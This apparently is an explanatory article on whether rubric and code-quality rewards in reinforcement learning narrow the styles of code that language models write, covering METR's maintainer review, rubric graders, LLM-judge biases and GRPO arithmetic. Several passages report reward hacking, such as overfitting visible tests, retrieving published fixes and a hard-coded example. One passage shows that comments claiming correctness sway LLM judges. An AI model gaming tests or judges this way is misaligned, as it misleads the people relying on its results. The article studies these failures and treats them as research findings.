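# Do rubric and code-quality rewards push models toward one style of solution?

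## Why do developers reward code quality as well as passing tests?

A large language model first learns to write code by predicting a very large body of existing text and code. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more common. The grader has mostly been a set of tests, short programs that run the model's code and compare its results with the right ones. Several companies now add a second score for how the code is written, because a program can pass every test and still be code that no careful programmer would accept.

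A code-quality score meant to reward good style may also favour *one* style, so that the model stops producing correct programs that look different. People often conflate three claims: that the score makes the code better, that code from language models is uniform, and that the score causes the uniformity. Each needs its own evidence, because a model's code could become better and more uniform over the same months for unrelated reasons.

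### How a model learns from tests

Researchers call the model under training the *policy*. It is a probability distribution over all possible answers to a given task. Running the model draws a sample from that distribution, so the same request can yield a different program each time. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, which is a single program for a small puzzle but a long series of actions for a coding agent, a model that works inside a real codebase with tools. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the company behind the Cursor code editor, describes rollouts in which the model reads and edits files, runs shell commands and searches the code. The result is the final state of the files.

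In each training step, the system picks some tasks, samples a group of rollouts for each one, and runs the tests. It then adjusts the model to make rollouts that scored above their group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for setting the size of each adjustment. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, for 768 steps. If all 16 rollouts for a problem earn the same score, none is above or below average, so that group contributes nothing to the adjustment.

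A score from tests is a *verifiable reward*, meaning that an automatic check of correctness determines it. The strict version gives 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, while a softer version gives the share of tests passed. Li and colleagues found no reliable gain from this partial credit, though it ought to help on hard problems, where no rollout passes every test. In their main comparison, a single attempt succeeded 40.9% of the time after training with partial credit and 40.6% without it. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeded was 55.6% with partial credit and 57.6% without. They attribute this partly to programs that overfit the test suite and get a high pass rate, while a nearly correct program that needs one small fix may score badly.

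The extreme case is *reward hacking*, which the US standards institute NIST describes as models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. A model might edit the test files or look up the published fix. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that builds the Qwen language models, reports an automated review of one model's rollouts. The review found overfitting to visible tests in 30% of rollouts, and these passed less often than the model's average (51.6% against 60.0%). It also found that the model retrieved a ready-made solution in 4.3% of rollouts, of which 72.3% passed.

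### What tests let through

Even when a model doesn't cheat, tests check only what their writers thought to check. The Qwen team writes that they "cover only a thin layer of intent". In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the most direct measurement of what tests miss.

METR started from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source projects. A model proposes a patch, and an automatic grader runs tests to see whether it works. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes how Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush recruited four active maintainers of three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from five models, of which the oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.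 The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also included human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of those. METR took 68% as the realistic ceiling and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model whose patches won approval 34% of the time scores 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the grader, and the models' scores averaged about 24 percentage points below the grader's. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) puts the rejected share at between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, which fits the figures before the correction.

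Style explains fewer of these rejections than the headline suggests. The maintainers sorted their objections into three kinds: the patch did not fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, meaning that it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. According to The Decoder, a meaningful share of the rejected patches simply did not fix the problem. Better tests would catch those patches without a reward for style. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the overall acceptance rate barely changed, but many patches went from failing the grader to failing only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, and GPT-5 did worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

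The 68% figure matters to anyone turning human review into a reward, because it means experienced maintainers refused about a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted. Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul told LeadDev that good or bad style "comes down to the maintainer's opinion", which probably explains part of the gap. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) shows the same mixture of quality problems and opinion in real projects. Some maintainers who labelled pull requests (proposed changes to a project) as slop cited bad code, an unreasonable size of change or missing proof of testing. Others said only that the change looked AI-generated, and most left no comment.

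METR's set-up also put the models at a disadvantage, because each had a single attempt and no chance to revise after feedback. Acceptance can be higher on live projects. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers merged 73.5% of the AI-written changes it examined, all of which were refactoring, meaning they rearranged code without altering its behaviour. The models METR tested are now old, and newer benchmarks, including the one in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, grade fitness for merging directly. The exact size of the gap between passing tests and being acceptable to merge will therefore have changed, but it is much harder to doubt that the gap exists.

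### Scoring how the code is written

A reward based only on tests gives every passing program the same score, however badly it is written. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gave this as its reason for adding a *code-quality reward* in October 2025. A code-quality reward is any reward that depends on how code is written rather than on whether it works. In *Introducing SWE-1.5*, Teo, Jha and colleagues blamed rewards from tests alone for "AI slop", meaning overly verbose code full of blocks that catch errors nobody expects.

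A code-quality reward can come from a *static analyser*, a program that inspects code without running it and reports faults such as unused imports or deep nesting. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it detects only the faults its rules describe. The alternative is an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's output. It can assess the code's purpose and clarity, but it can also make mistakes or overrate code that only looks careful.

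Developers often hand the judge a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that the judge marks as met or unmet. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the standard formula:

rubric reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

Gunjal and colleagues worked on medical and scientific questions, with 7 to 20 criteria per question and weights from 1.0 for "essential" to 0.3 for "optional". A test suite fits the same formula as a rubric with one criterion, that the answer is correct. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark. This worked better in their experiments, though it hides how much each criterion counted.

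Companies mix these graders. Teo and colleagues combined tests, rubrics for quality and approach, and an agent that tries out the finished product in a web browser. OpenAI (2025) trained codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent, to pass tests and to write code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences". Cursor rewards correctness, succinctness, conformity to engineering principles and coding style. It adds new rewards when bad habits appear, such as when its model began leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments. Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) lists penalties for needless complexity, duplicated logic, dead code and departure from the conventions of the surrounding codebase. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) keeps tests as the main reward, but its rubric also covers how the model works, with a criterion against skipping a project's relevant tests after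 a fix.

Developers combine different kinds of checks because each has its own weaknesses. According to the Qwen team, tests are easy to run and fairly hard to fool but shallow. LLM judges are also easy to run and closer to what people want, but easier to exploit. Expert reviewers are thorough and reliable but far too slow for training. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers by Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), recommends using preference scores for secondary goals and, where possible, only once the code has run correctly. Otherwise a polished program that fails could outscore one that works.

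### Four programs that pass

In an invented example of the difficulty, the function `winner` takes a list of election votes in which one candidate has more than half, and must return that candidate. There are three tests: the votes a, b, a should give "a"; the votes b, b, b, a should give "b"; and a single vote for c should give "c".

The *hard-coded* program ignores the votes and recognises the tests by their length:

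```python
def winner(votes):
    if len(votes) == 3:
        return "a"
    if len(votes) == 4:
        return "b"
    return "c"
```

The *sloppy* program does solve the task, with an import it never uses, an error handler with nothing useful to do, and a full recount for every single vote:

```python
import os

def winner(votes):
    result = None
    try:
        for v in votes:
            n = 0
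            for w in votes:
                if w == v:
                    n = n + 1
            if n > len(votes) / 2:
                if result is None:
                    result = v
    except Exception:
        return None
    return result
```

The *counting* program is what most Python programmers would write. It tallies the votes with a tool from the standard library and takes the top entry:

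```python
from collections import Counter

def winner(votes):
    return Counter(votes).most_common(1)[0][0]
```

The *cancelling* program is just as clean and much less common:

```python
def winner(votes):
    leader, lead = None, 0
    for vote in votes:
        if lead == 0:
            leader = vote
        lead += 1 if vote == leader else -1
    return leader
```

It keeps one provisional leader, adds a point for each vote that agrees and removes a point for each that does not. When the lead falls to zero, the next vote names a new leader. Votes for different candidates cancel in pairs, and a candidate with more than half the votes cannot cancel out completely, so that candidate is left standing at the end. (Textbooks call it the Boyer–Moore majority vote algorithm.)

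All four pass, so tests alone reward them equally. A static analyser would catch the sloppy program's unused import, but it would probably find little wrong with the hard-coded one, which is short and neat. Now suppose a developer adds a rubric with three reasonable-sounding criteria:

| Program | No hard-coded answers (weight 1) | No unused code (weight 0.5) | Uses the standard library where it can (weight 0.5) | Rubric reward |
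|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded | unmet | met | unmet | 0.25 |
| Sloppy | met | unmet | unmet | 0.50 |
| Counting | met | met | met | 1.00 |
| Cancelling | met | met | unmet | 0.75 |

The rubric ranks the hard-coded and sloppy programs last, as intended. It also ranks the cancelling program, which has nothing wrong with it, below the counting one. Here the developer could avoid this by deleting the third criterion, and the two clean programs would tie. But that criterion is there because library functions keep code short and other programmers already know them. Cosine rewards the reuse of existing abstractions for much the same reasons. OpenAI has warned of a related risk with its own automated code reviewer, that a model that over-optimises for the reward may drift towards "overly cautious or stylised outputs".

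Whether losing the cancelling program matters depends on what kind of variety is lost with it. *Surface diversity* is variety in naming and layout. For example, one version of the program uses the name `leader`, while another uses `candidate` and adds a comment. Losing this variety is often welcome, because code is easier to read when it all looks the same. Many teams already run automatic formatters to remove it, and ignoring a project's standards was one of the quality faults that METR's maintainers could cite.

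*Structural diversity* is variety in how a program is organized. The counting method could call `Counter`, build its own table of totals in a loop, or use a separate function to do the counting. Sharing a structure helps within one project, but the same structure may suit the next project badly.

*Algorithmic diversity* is variety in the method that solves the problem. To find the majority candidate in a list of votes, a program can count the votes for each candidate, cancel votes for different candidates in pairs, or sort the list and take the middle entry. Counting stores a total for every candidate, which takes a lot of memory with a hundred million different names, while cancelling stores only two values however long the list is. But if nobody has a majority, counting still finds the candidate with the most votes, while cancelling may return the wrong name. A model that has lost one of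 these methods will serve some users worse, even if it still passes every test. On harder problems, where nobody knows in advance which method will work, losing methods can also make the model fail, because ten attempts based on the same mistaken idea are little more likely to succeed than one.

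## Which correct solutions do these rewards mark down?

In the invented rubric above, the cancelling program lost a quarter of its marks for not using the standard library. Real scoring systems make similar deductions. How often they do so depends largely on where the standard comes from: an LLM that has read the codebase, the people who maintain it, one human-written patch, or a large collection of past edits. Of the four systems described below, only the one that compares a model's patch with a human patch used its score to train a code-writing model. The other three grade or rank finished code, but a developer could use their scores as rewards, and the same programs would then receive lower rewards.

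### Rubrics written for one codebase

A rubric based on a bug report alone tends to be vague, because its writer does not know which files and functions matter. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, 2026) therefore uses a coding agent to write the rubric. The agent searches the repository, opens the relevant files and lists criteria for the issue, each with a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have). An LLM judge then grades each patch against the list without running any code, and the standard formula turns its verdicts into a score.

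Each criterion belongs to one of four axes:

- *File change*: the edits are small, local and sufficient.
- *Spec alignment*: the patch does what the issue asks.
- *Integrity*: the patch does not weaken tests, rename things en masse or add needless dependencies.
- *Runtime*: the changed code should behave properly when it runs.

The team tried this on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics, GPT-5 graded, and two Qwen models each made 16 attempts per issue. For the weaker Qwen model, picking an attempt at random solved 22.6% of the issues, picking the one with the highest rubric score solved 40.6%, and a perfect selector would have solved 51.4%. Patches that passed the tests mostly scored between 0.85 and 1, while failing patches often scored around 0.4 or 0.5. The scores had an ROC-AUC of 0.886, which means that a random passing patch scores higher than a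 random failing one about 89% of the time.

Some patches passed the tests but still scored below 0.7. For a sample of 100 issues, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the criteria these patches failed, using the human patch and the official tests as a guide. It classed 54% of the failed criteria as useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. It classed the other 46% as of little use because they demanded one particular fix where several would work, repeated another criterion, or contradicted the issue. The split is approximate because an LLM did the sorting.

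The rubric for one issue in the plotting library Matplotlib has both kinds of criterion. Saving a figure that contained a small inset plot could crash the program. A Qwen model's patch returned an empty box of zero size whenever the drawing component was missing. This stopped the crash and passed the tests, but the saved figure no longer placed the inset correctly. Some of the rubric's criteria covered this, such as preserving the inset's position and size, and any user would want the patch marked down for failing them.

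The same rubric also required the patch to set `self.figure` inside a named method, before a particular call. A patch that fetched the missing component from the figure and passed it along should fix the crash just as well, but would lose marks on two criteria. In a rubric for the web framework Django, one criterion confined the changes to a 13-line range in one file. In a rubric for another Matplotlib issue, one criterion accepted a fix in either of two places, but another gave credit for only one of them.

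Rubrics written with access to the codebase are more useful but also more prescriptive. Without access, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that a patch should target the code paths for relational operators. With access, it wrote that the patch should add a `visit_Compare` method to a class called `EvaluateFalseTransformer`. The second version leaves much less to the judge's interpretation, and rubrics written with access led to better patch selection, by 4.0 percentage points for one Qwen model and 1.4 for the other. But the second version also names one implementation, so a patch that correctly solves the problem elsewhere fails that criterion. Regrading the patch would usually give the same result, because when GPT-5 graded a sample of Claude's criteria five times each, it gave the same verdict every time for 98% of them.

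The clearest sign of over-specification is that the rubrics mark down human patches that the projects merged. These patches all pass the tests, yet they averaged 0.82 under rubrics by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.87 under rubrics by Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.67 under rubrics by the much weaker Qwen3-32B. Raghavendra and colleagues report that the file-change axis repeatedly caused problems, because the rubrics could be stricter about where to make an edit than the real fix was. Some of the lost marks may reflect genuine flaws in the human patches, but a model trained on these scores would still score higher by doing what the rubric-writing model expected than by doing what the maintainers did.

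### Criteria from maintainers

For FrontierCode, a benchmark released in June 2026, Cognition had more than 20 maintainers, who know which conventions matter in their own projects, write the tasks and grading criteria. They spent over 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks, which come from 36 open-source projects. Tests check that the patch works and breaks nothing else, and other automatic checks cover formatting and the size of the change. An LLM assesses whether the patch is readable, well designed and consistent with the project's conventions.

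Each criterion is either a *blocker*, meaning a maintainer would reject a patch that failed it, or a *non-blocker*, as most style criteria are. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets its score from the standard formula. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at launch, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

This scoring makes it very important which matters of form count as blockers. In Cognition's own example, the model must add a function called `LOG_WARNING()` to a C++ project and use it wherever the program prints a warning. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the message to the standard error stream, which normally appears on the user's screen. One blocker requires a warning of several lines to go through a single call, like this (with invented messages):

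```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n"
              << "Some tools may reject the result.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the other lines straight to the error stream:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Some tools may reject the result.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, but the second one fails the whole task. Cognition defends the blocker by arguing that the second version assumes `LOG_WARNING()` will always write to `std::cerr`. If a developer later sent warnings to a file, the first line of this message would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. That is a real problem for a future maintainer, although no test of the current behaviour could detect it. The second version also arguably does only part of what the task asked. Whether it deserves zero or a small deduction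 is a judgement call, which here is left to the maintainer.

Cognition checks whether FrontierCode's rubrics are too rigid. Each task's author writes a valid solution that differs from the standard one, and if it fails, the rubric needs to change. The author also tries to get a passing score with a lazy or incorrect patch, and writes four solutions of different quality to see whether their scores spread from 0 to 100%. Where a test depends on a detail such as a function's name or the wording of an error, an LLM can adapt the test to the submitted code. These precautions are sensible, but one alternative solution reveals only the criteria it happens to break, and its writer has the same habits as the rubric's writer. Cognition reports an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but it applies that figure to false positives in one place and to all misclassifications in another, so it is unclear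 how many valid alternatives FrontierCode still rejects.

Such care is also hard to apply to training. At 40 hours per task, ten thousand training tasks would take 400,000 hours of maintainers' time. A developer who wants that many rubrics will probably have an LLM write them, and will then run into the over-specified criteria that Raghavendra and colleagues found.

### Closeness to one human patch

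Some rewards have no list of criteria at all. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, a project led by Meta, gave a model a real bug report and the relevant files, and rewarded it for producing a patch whose text resembled the one that the project had merged. A badly formatted answer earned −1. Any other answer earned a similarity score between 0 and 1 from `SequenceMatcher`, a standard Python tool, which looks for matching stretches of text:

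similarity = 2 × (number of matching characters) ÷ (total characters in both texts)

This reward needs no tests and no working installation of the project, so the team could draw on about 11 million pull requests. But it marks down every difference from the human patch.

Suppose a function should return the average of a list of numbers, or zero if the list is empty, but crashes on an empty list because it divides by zero. Comparing only the corrected line, the scores for three possible patches are:

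| Patch | Works? | Similarity to the human patch |
|---|---|---|
| `return sum(xs) / len(xs) if xs else 0.0` (the human patch) | yes | 1.00 |
| `return sum(xs) / max(len(xs), 1)` | yes | 0.70 |
| `return sum(xs) / len(xs) if xs else 1.0` | no | 0.97 |

The second patch divides by one when the list is empty, which also gives zero. It returns the same result as the human patch for every list of numbers, but only 25 of its 32 characters match the human line. The third patch gives the wrong answer for an empty list but differs from the human line by only one character. In a group of these three rollouts, the average reward is 0.89, so training would make the wrong patch more likely and the correct alternative less likely. A full patch file usually includes unchanged lines around the edit, which would bring the scores closer together but leave them in the same order.

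SWE-RL still improved Llama 3.3 70B considerably. Wei and colleagues trained the model for 1,600 steps, and it reached 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified, then the best reported result for a model under 100 billion parameters. To get this score, the system generated 500 patches per issue and used tests to choose among them. The reward can work because a patch that looks nothing like the human one is usually wrong.

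Raghavendra and colleagues found the same when they used similarity to choose between finished patches. An agent wrote a reference patch for each issue, and an LLM judge picked the attempt closest to it. This solved 35.0% of the issues, compared with 22.6% for a random choice and 40.6% for rubrics. Picking the attempt most similar to the other 15 solved 33.2%. They note that comparing attempts with a reference patch can underrate correct fixes written in a different style. So similarity is useful evidence that a patch is correct, and rewarding it will improve a model on average but discourage correct solutions that few others would write.

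### Scores learned from past edits

A *reward model* is trained to give an answer a numerical score. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained a family of reward models to score code on correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security. Much of the training data came from GitHub, where each edit supplies two versions of the same code. If a developer made the edit to improve readability, the later version counts as more readable. The models learned to score the preferred version higher in more than 350,000 pairs, some from programming contests and some with bugs added on purpose. A user can ask for a score on one criterion or on several at once.

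On about 8,900 test pairs, the largest model agreed with the recorded preference 94.3% of the time for correctness, 95.2% for memory use, 94.6% for security, 87.6% for readability and 85.0% for speed. Guessing would give 50%. Earlier reward models did far worse on everything except correctness. On readability, Athene-RM-70B, a general-purpose model with twice as many parameters, reached 75.5%. AceCodeRM-32B, which was built for code, reached only 46.4%, so using it off the shelf to reward readable code would reward something else.

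High accuracy on these pairs doesn't show how the model scores two equally good programs. In each pair, someone changed the code for a reason, so one version is better by at least that person's standard. Neither the counting program nor the cancelling program is a revision of the other. A rubric of yes-or-no criteria can give them the same score, but a reward model that outputs a decimal number will almost never score two different programs exactly the same. It will score one higher, probably the one that looks more like the code developers ended up with in the past.

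Paul and colleagues trained only on commits from before March 2019, to keep the training data separate from the test data. Those edits therefore can't show a preference for newer idioms, such as the `match` statement that Python gained in 2021.

Scoring each criterion separately gives unusual code some protection. The cancelling program should beat the counting program on memory use, even if it loses on readability. But this protection disappears if a developer gives readability most of the weight. Scoring one criterion at a time was also slightly more accurate than listing all five in the request (89.8% against 88.2% for a mid-sized model).

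### Effects and form

Some criteria concern *effects*, meaning what happens because of the code, and others concern *form*, meaning how the code looks or where it sits. A program can meet an effect criterion by any method that produces the right effect, but a form criterion rules out some programs regardless of what they do.

| Criterion | Source | Concerns | Working code that loses marks |
|---|---|---|---|
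| The inset keeps its size and position | Raghavendra and colleagues | effect | a patch that stops the crash but misplaces the inset |
| The patch sets `self.figure` before a named call | Raghavendra and colleagues | form | a patch that supplies the missing component directly |
| The changes stay within 13 given lines | Raghavendra and colleagues | form | a correct fix elsewhere in the file |
| The model's new tests fail on the old code | Cognition | effect | a good fix whose tests would pass without it |
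| A long warning uses one call to `LOG_WARNING()` | Cognition | form, with a possible later effect | a patch that prints the remaining lines separately |
| The text resembles the human patch | Wei and colleagues | form | any fix with different wording |
| The code uses little memory | Paul and colleagues | effect | the counting program, if there are many candidates |
| The code is readable and maintainable | Paul and colleagues | form, for its effect on readers | code unlike the versions developers preferred |

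The main defence of form criteria, in the last row, is that other programmers have to read and change the code, and its form affects how quickly and safely they can do so. If every file in a project reports warnings in the same way, a maintainer can find them all with one search and change them all in one place. If some files use a second method, even a good one, that search will miss some warnings. A 2019 study by Hofmeister and colleagues also found that programmers take longer to understand code with shorter names. Cosine's penalty for departing from the conventions of the surrounding code rests on similar reasoning.

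This defence works best for conventions that differ between projects. A model that learns to follow them will write differently in different codebases, so its overall output can stay varied. The defence is weaker for a preference that applies everywhere, such as always using a library function, because no particular codebase requires it. It is also weak for criteria that specify where a fix should go, like the Django one, when another place would suit the project equally well. And if a single LLM writes the rubrics for every project, its own preferences may appear in all of them, even if it reads each codebase carefully.

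### What changes an LLM judge's verdict

A judge that reads code without running it can mark down a correct solution for how it is written, even when the criterion covers only what the code does. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked eight language models whether functions were correct and compared the answers with test results. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but it accepted only 72% of the correct Java functions and 46% of the correct Python ones, along with half of the incorrect Java functions. The researchers checked a sample of the models' mistakes by hand and found correct functions that a judge had rejected for being inefficient, although the question was only about correctness.

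To find out what sways a judge, an experimenter can change a program's appearance and leave its behaviour alone. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, did this with human-written solutions to beginners' contest problems in five programming languages. They took 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each language, removed the comments, and then added a misleading comment, random variable names or a function that the program never uses. The judges had to decide whether each program was correct. The following are the percentages of correct Python programs that four of the judges accepted:

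| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 79.7 | 64.2 | 49.0 |
| Comment claiming that the code is correct | 92.2 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 83.3 |
| Comment suggesting that the author is a beginner | 79.6 | 76.0 | 53.2 | 49.5 |
| Comment describing the wrong task | 60.5 | 68.8 | 48.7 | 24.5 |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 87.3 | 84.3 | 73.0 | 50.0 |
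| One unused function | 77.7 | 81.6 | 60.7 | 44.4 |

Comments had the largest effects. A comment that described the wrong task lowered acceptance of correct programs by 11 to 25 percentage points. These judges were deciding whether the program worked, which a false comment doesn't change. A code-quality judge should deduct something for a false comment, because it would mislead a human reader. A comment claiming the code was correct raised acceptance by 7 to 34 points and also made the judges more likely to accept incorrect programs.

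Names made of 24 random letters are hard to read, but they usually made the judges more favourable. In a follow-up test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, one-letter names lowered the ratings, while names of two or more random letters raised them, and longer names raised them further. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight raised Gemini's acceptance of correct programs from 79.7% to 89.3% and reduced the share of incorrect programs it caught from 63.5% to 46.7%. A judge like this would rate a concise program with short names below a bloated one, so the reward would encourage the faults that developers add it to remove.

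When the judge wrote test cases first, the average shift fell from 5.2 to 4.2 points for correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 points for incorrect ones. But overall accuracy on the unaltered programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%.

These judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and a narrow yes-or-no criterion gives a judge less room to err than a general question about correctness. But newer models may not be immune. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports results on *CruxEval*, a benchmark in which a model reads a short program and predicts its output. GPT-5.2 scored 99.2% on the original programs but only about 76.4% after the researchers renamed the variables, and about the same when they rewrote the code without changing its meaning. Gemini 3 Pro did equally well on the originals and its score fell less, while most of the other models' scores changed little.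 Predicting an output is a different task from grading, but a judge that misreads a program because its variables have unusual names cannot grade its behaviour fairly.

The wording of the judge's prompt also affects its verdicts. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) kept the code fixed and changed only the prompt. When choosing the better of two sets of unit tests, a GPT-based judge was right 77.5% of the time with a neutral prompt and 62.5% with a distracting one. Two developers using the same judge and criteria could therefore reward different code if they worded their prompts differently.

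A judge may also prefer code that resembles its own. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) lists this among the known weaknesses of LLM evaluators, citing earlier research. The experiment by Moon and colleagues cannot show how strong this preference is for code, because people wrote all the programs it used. The preference would matter most where a company uses one of its own models to grade another, since the reward would then favour habits the two models already share. Raghavendra and colleagues reduced this risk by using Qwen to write the patches, Claude to write the rubrics and GPT-5 to grade the patches.

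## How can a slight preference for one style crowd out the others?

A style deduction can be very small. A clean but unusual program might score 0.88 where a conventional one scores 0.90. But GRPO compares each rollout with the others in its group, and many developers add a KL penalty, a term that holds the policy close to the model it started from. Under some common settings, these calculations can turn a difference of 0.02 into a strong and repeated push towards one style.

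### How GRPO rescales a small difference

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for training a mathematics model, with 64 sampled answers per question. For each answer it computes an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards are spread around their average. The further a rollout's advantage is from zero, the harder training pushes the model towards or away from that rollout.

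Suppose eight rollouts all pass the tests. Six are in one style and get a style score of 0.90, and two are in another and get 0.88. The average is 0.895 and the standard deviation is about 0.0087. The table compares this group with one in which six rollouts pass and two fail, with tests as the only reward:

| Rollouts | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six in the favoured style | 0.90 | +0.005 | +0.58 |
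| Two in the other style | 0.88 | −0.015 | −1.73 |
| Six that pass | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| Two that fail | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |

Because the advantages are identical, GRPO pushes the model away from the slightly less favoured style as hard as it would from broken code. When a group has only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them, so a gap of 0.0002 would give the same advantages as a gap of 0.02. Some implementations, including the one in *AgentMath* (2025), add a small constant to the standard deviation to keep the calculation stable, but this has little effect when the gap is much larger than the constant.

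Without the division, the style difference gives advantages of +0.005 and −0.015, which are 50 times smaller than the +0.25 and −0.75 for passing and failing. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO that removes the division, and Cursor also removed it when training Composer 2. The paper objected that the division gives extra weight to questions where nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail, because their rewards vary little. Rewards can vary just as little when all the rollouts pass and differ only in their style scores.

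A rollout gets the strongest push when it is the only one of its kind in the group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives the example of a group of eight split seven to one. A single program that scores slightly below the seven others gets an advantage of −2.65, and one that scores slightly above them gets +2.65. Dividing by the group's standard deviation therefore amplifies whatever preference the score has, whether the preferred style is common or rare. A rare style can spread as quickly if the judge scores it higher as it can vanish if the judge scores it lower.

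When some rollouts in a group fail their tests, the style difference has little effect. If four rollouts in one style score 0.90, two in another style score 0.88, and two fail and score zero, the advantages are +0.59, +0.54 and −1.73, so both styles gain by nearly the same amount. The style score matters most on tasks that the model already solves reliably, and those become more common as training succeeds.

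When tests are the only source of reward, a group of attempts with identical rewards has no effect on the model, and such groups are common. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to estimate that 44% of groups of eight would have identical rewards. That figure includes groups in which every attempt fails, and code may differ from mathematics. But when a developer adds a style score, any group of passing programs that differ slightly in style produces a full-sized update based only on style.

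GRPO also applies one advantage to every token, or fragment of text, in a rollout. If a program loses 0.02 for a missing comment, training makes both its algorithm and its lack of comments less likely. Over many groups, the effect on algorithms should average out unless the model comments some algorithms more often than others. For example, if the model tends to write the cancelling program tersely and the counting program with a docstring, a preference for docstrings would gradually reduce the use of cancelling, even though no criterion covers algorithms.

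The original formula also affects form by dividing each rollout's contribution by its length. According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, this favours short answers among those with a positive advantage and long answers among those with a negative one. A model could therefore drift towards shorter passing programs without any reward for brevity, and an observer might wrongly attribute the change to a rubric.

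### Where a KL penalty would let the policy settle

The KL penalty might be expected to protect variety, since it discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. The usual training objective is:

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The *KL divergence* measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the developer chooses β to set the strength of the penalty. Because the objective is explicit, it is possible to calculate which policy would maximise it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. This condition gives, for every answer:

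log(final probability) = log(starting probability) + reward ÷ β + a constant

The constant is the same for all answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking exponentials gives:

final probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The constant cancels when we divide one solution's probability by another's, so the final ratio is the starting ratio multiplied by exp(reward gap ÷ β). This ratio grows exponentially with the reward gap, and it grows faster when β is smaller.

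Take two equally correct styles that start at 60% and 40%, with the first scoring 0.05 higher. The starting ratio is 1.5. With β at 0.1, the final ratio is 1.5 × exp(0.5), or about 2.5, which gives the favoured style 71%. With β at 0.01, it is 1.5 × exp(5), or about 223, and the favoured style ends at 99.6%. The next table also covers the opposite case, in which the judge prefers the less common style:

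| β | Final share of the favoured style if it starts at 60% | Final share of the favoured style if it starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 41.2% |
| 0.1 | 71.2% | 52.4% |
| 0.04 | 84.0% | 69.9% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 99.0% |

*DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe 0.001 as a common setting. They calculate that at 0.001, if two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. They conclude that a loss of variety can be the correct solution to the problem developers set, rather than a sign that training went wrong.

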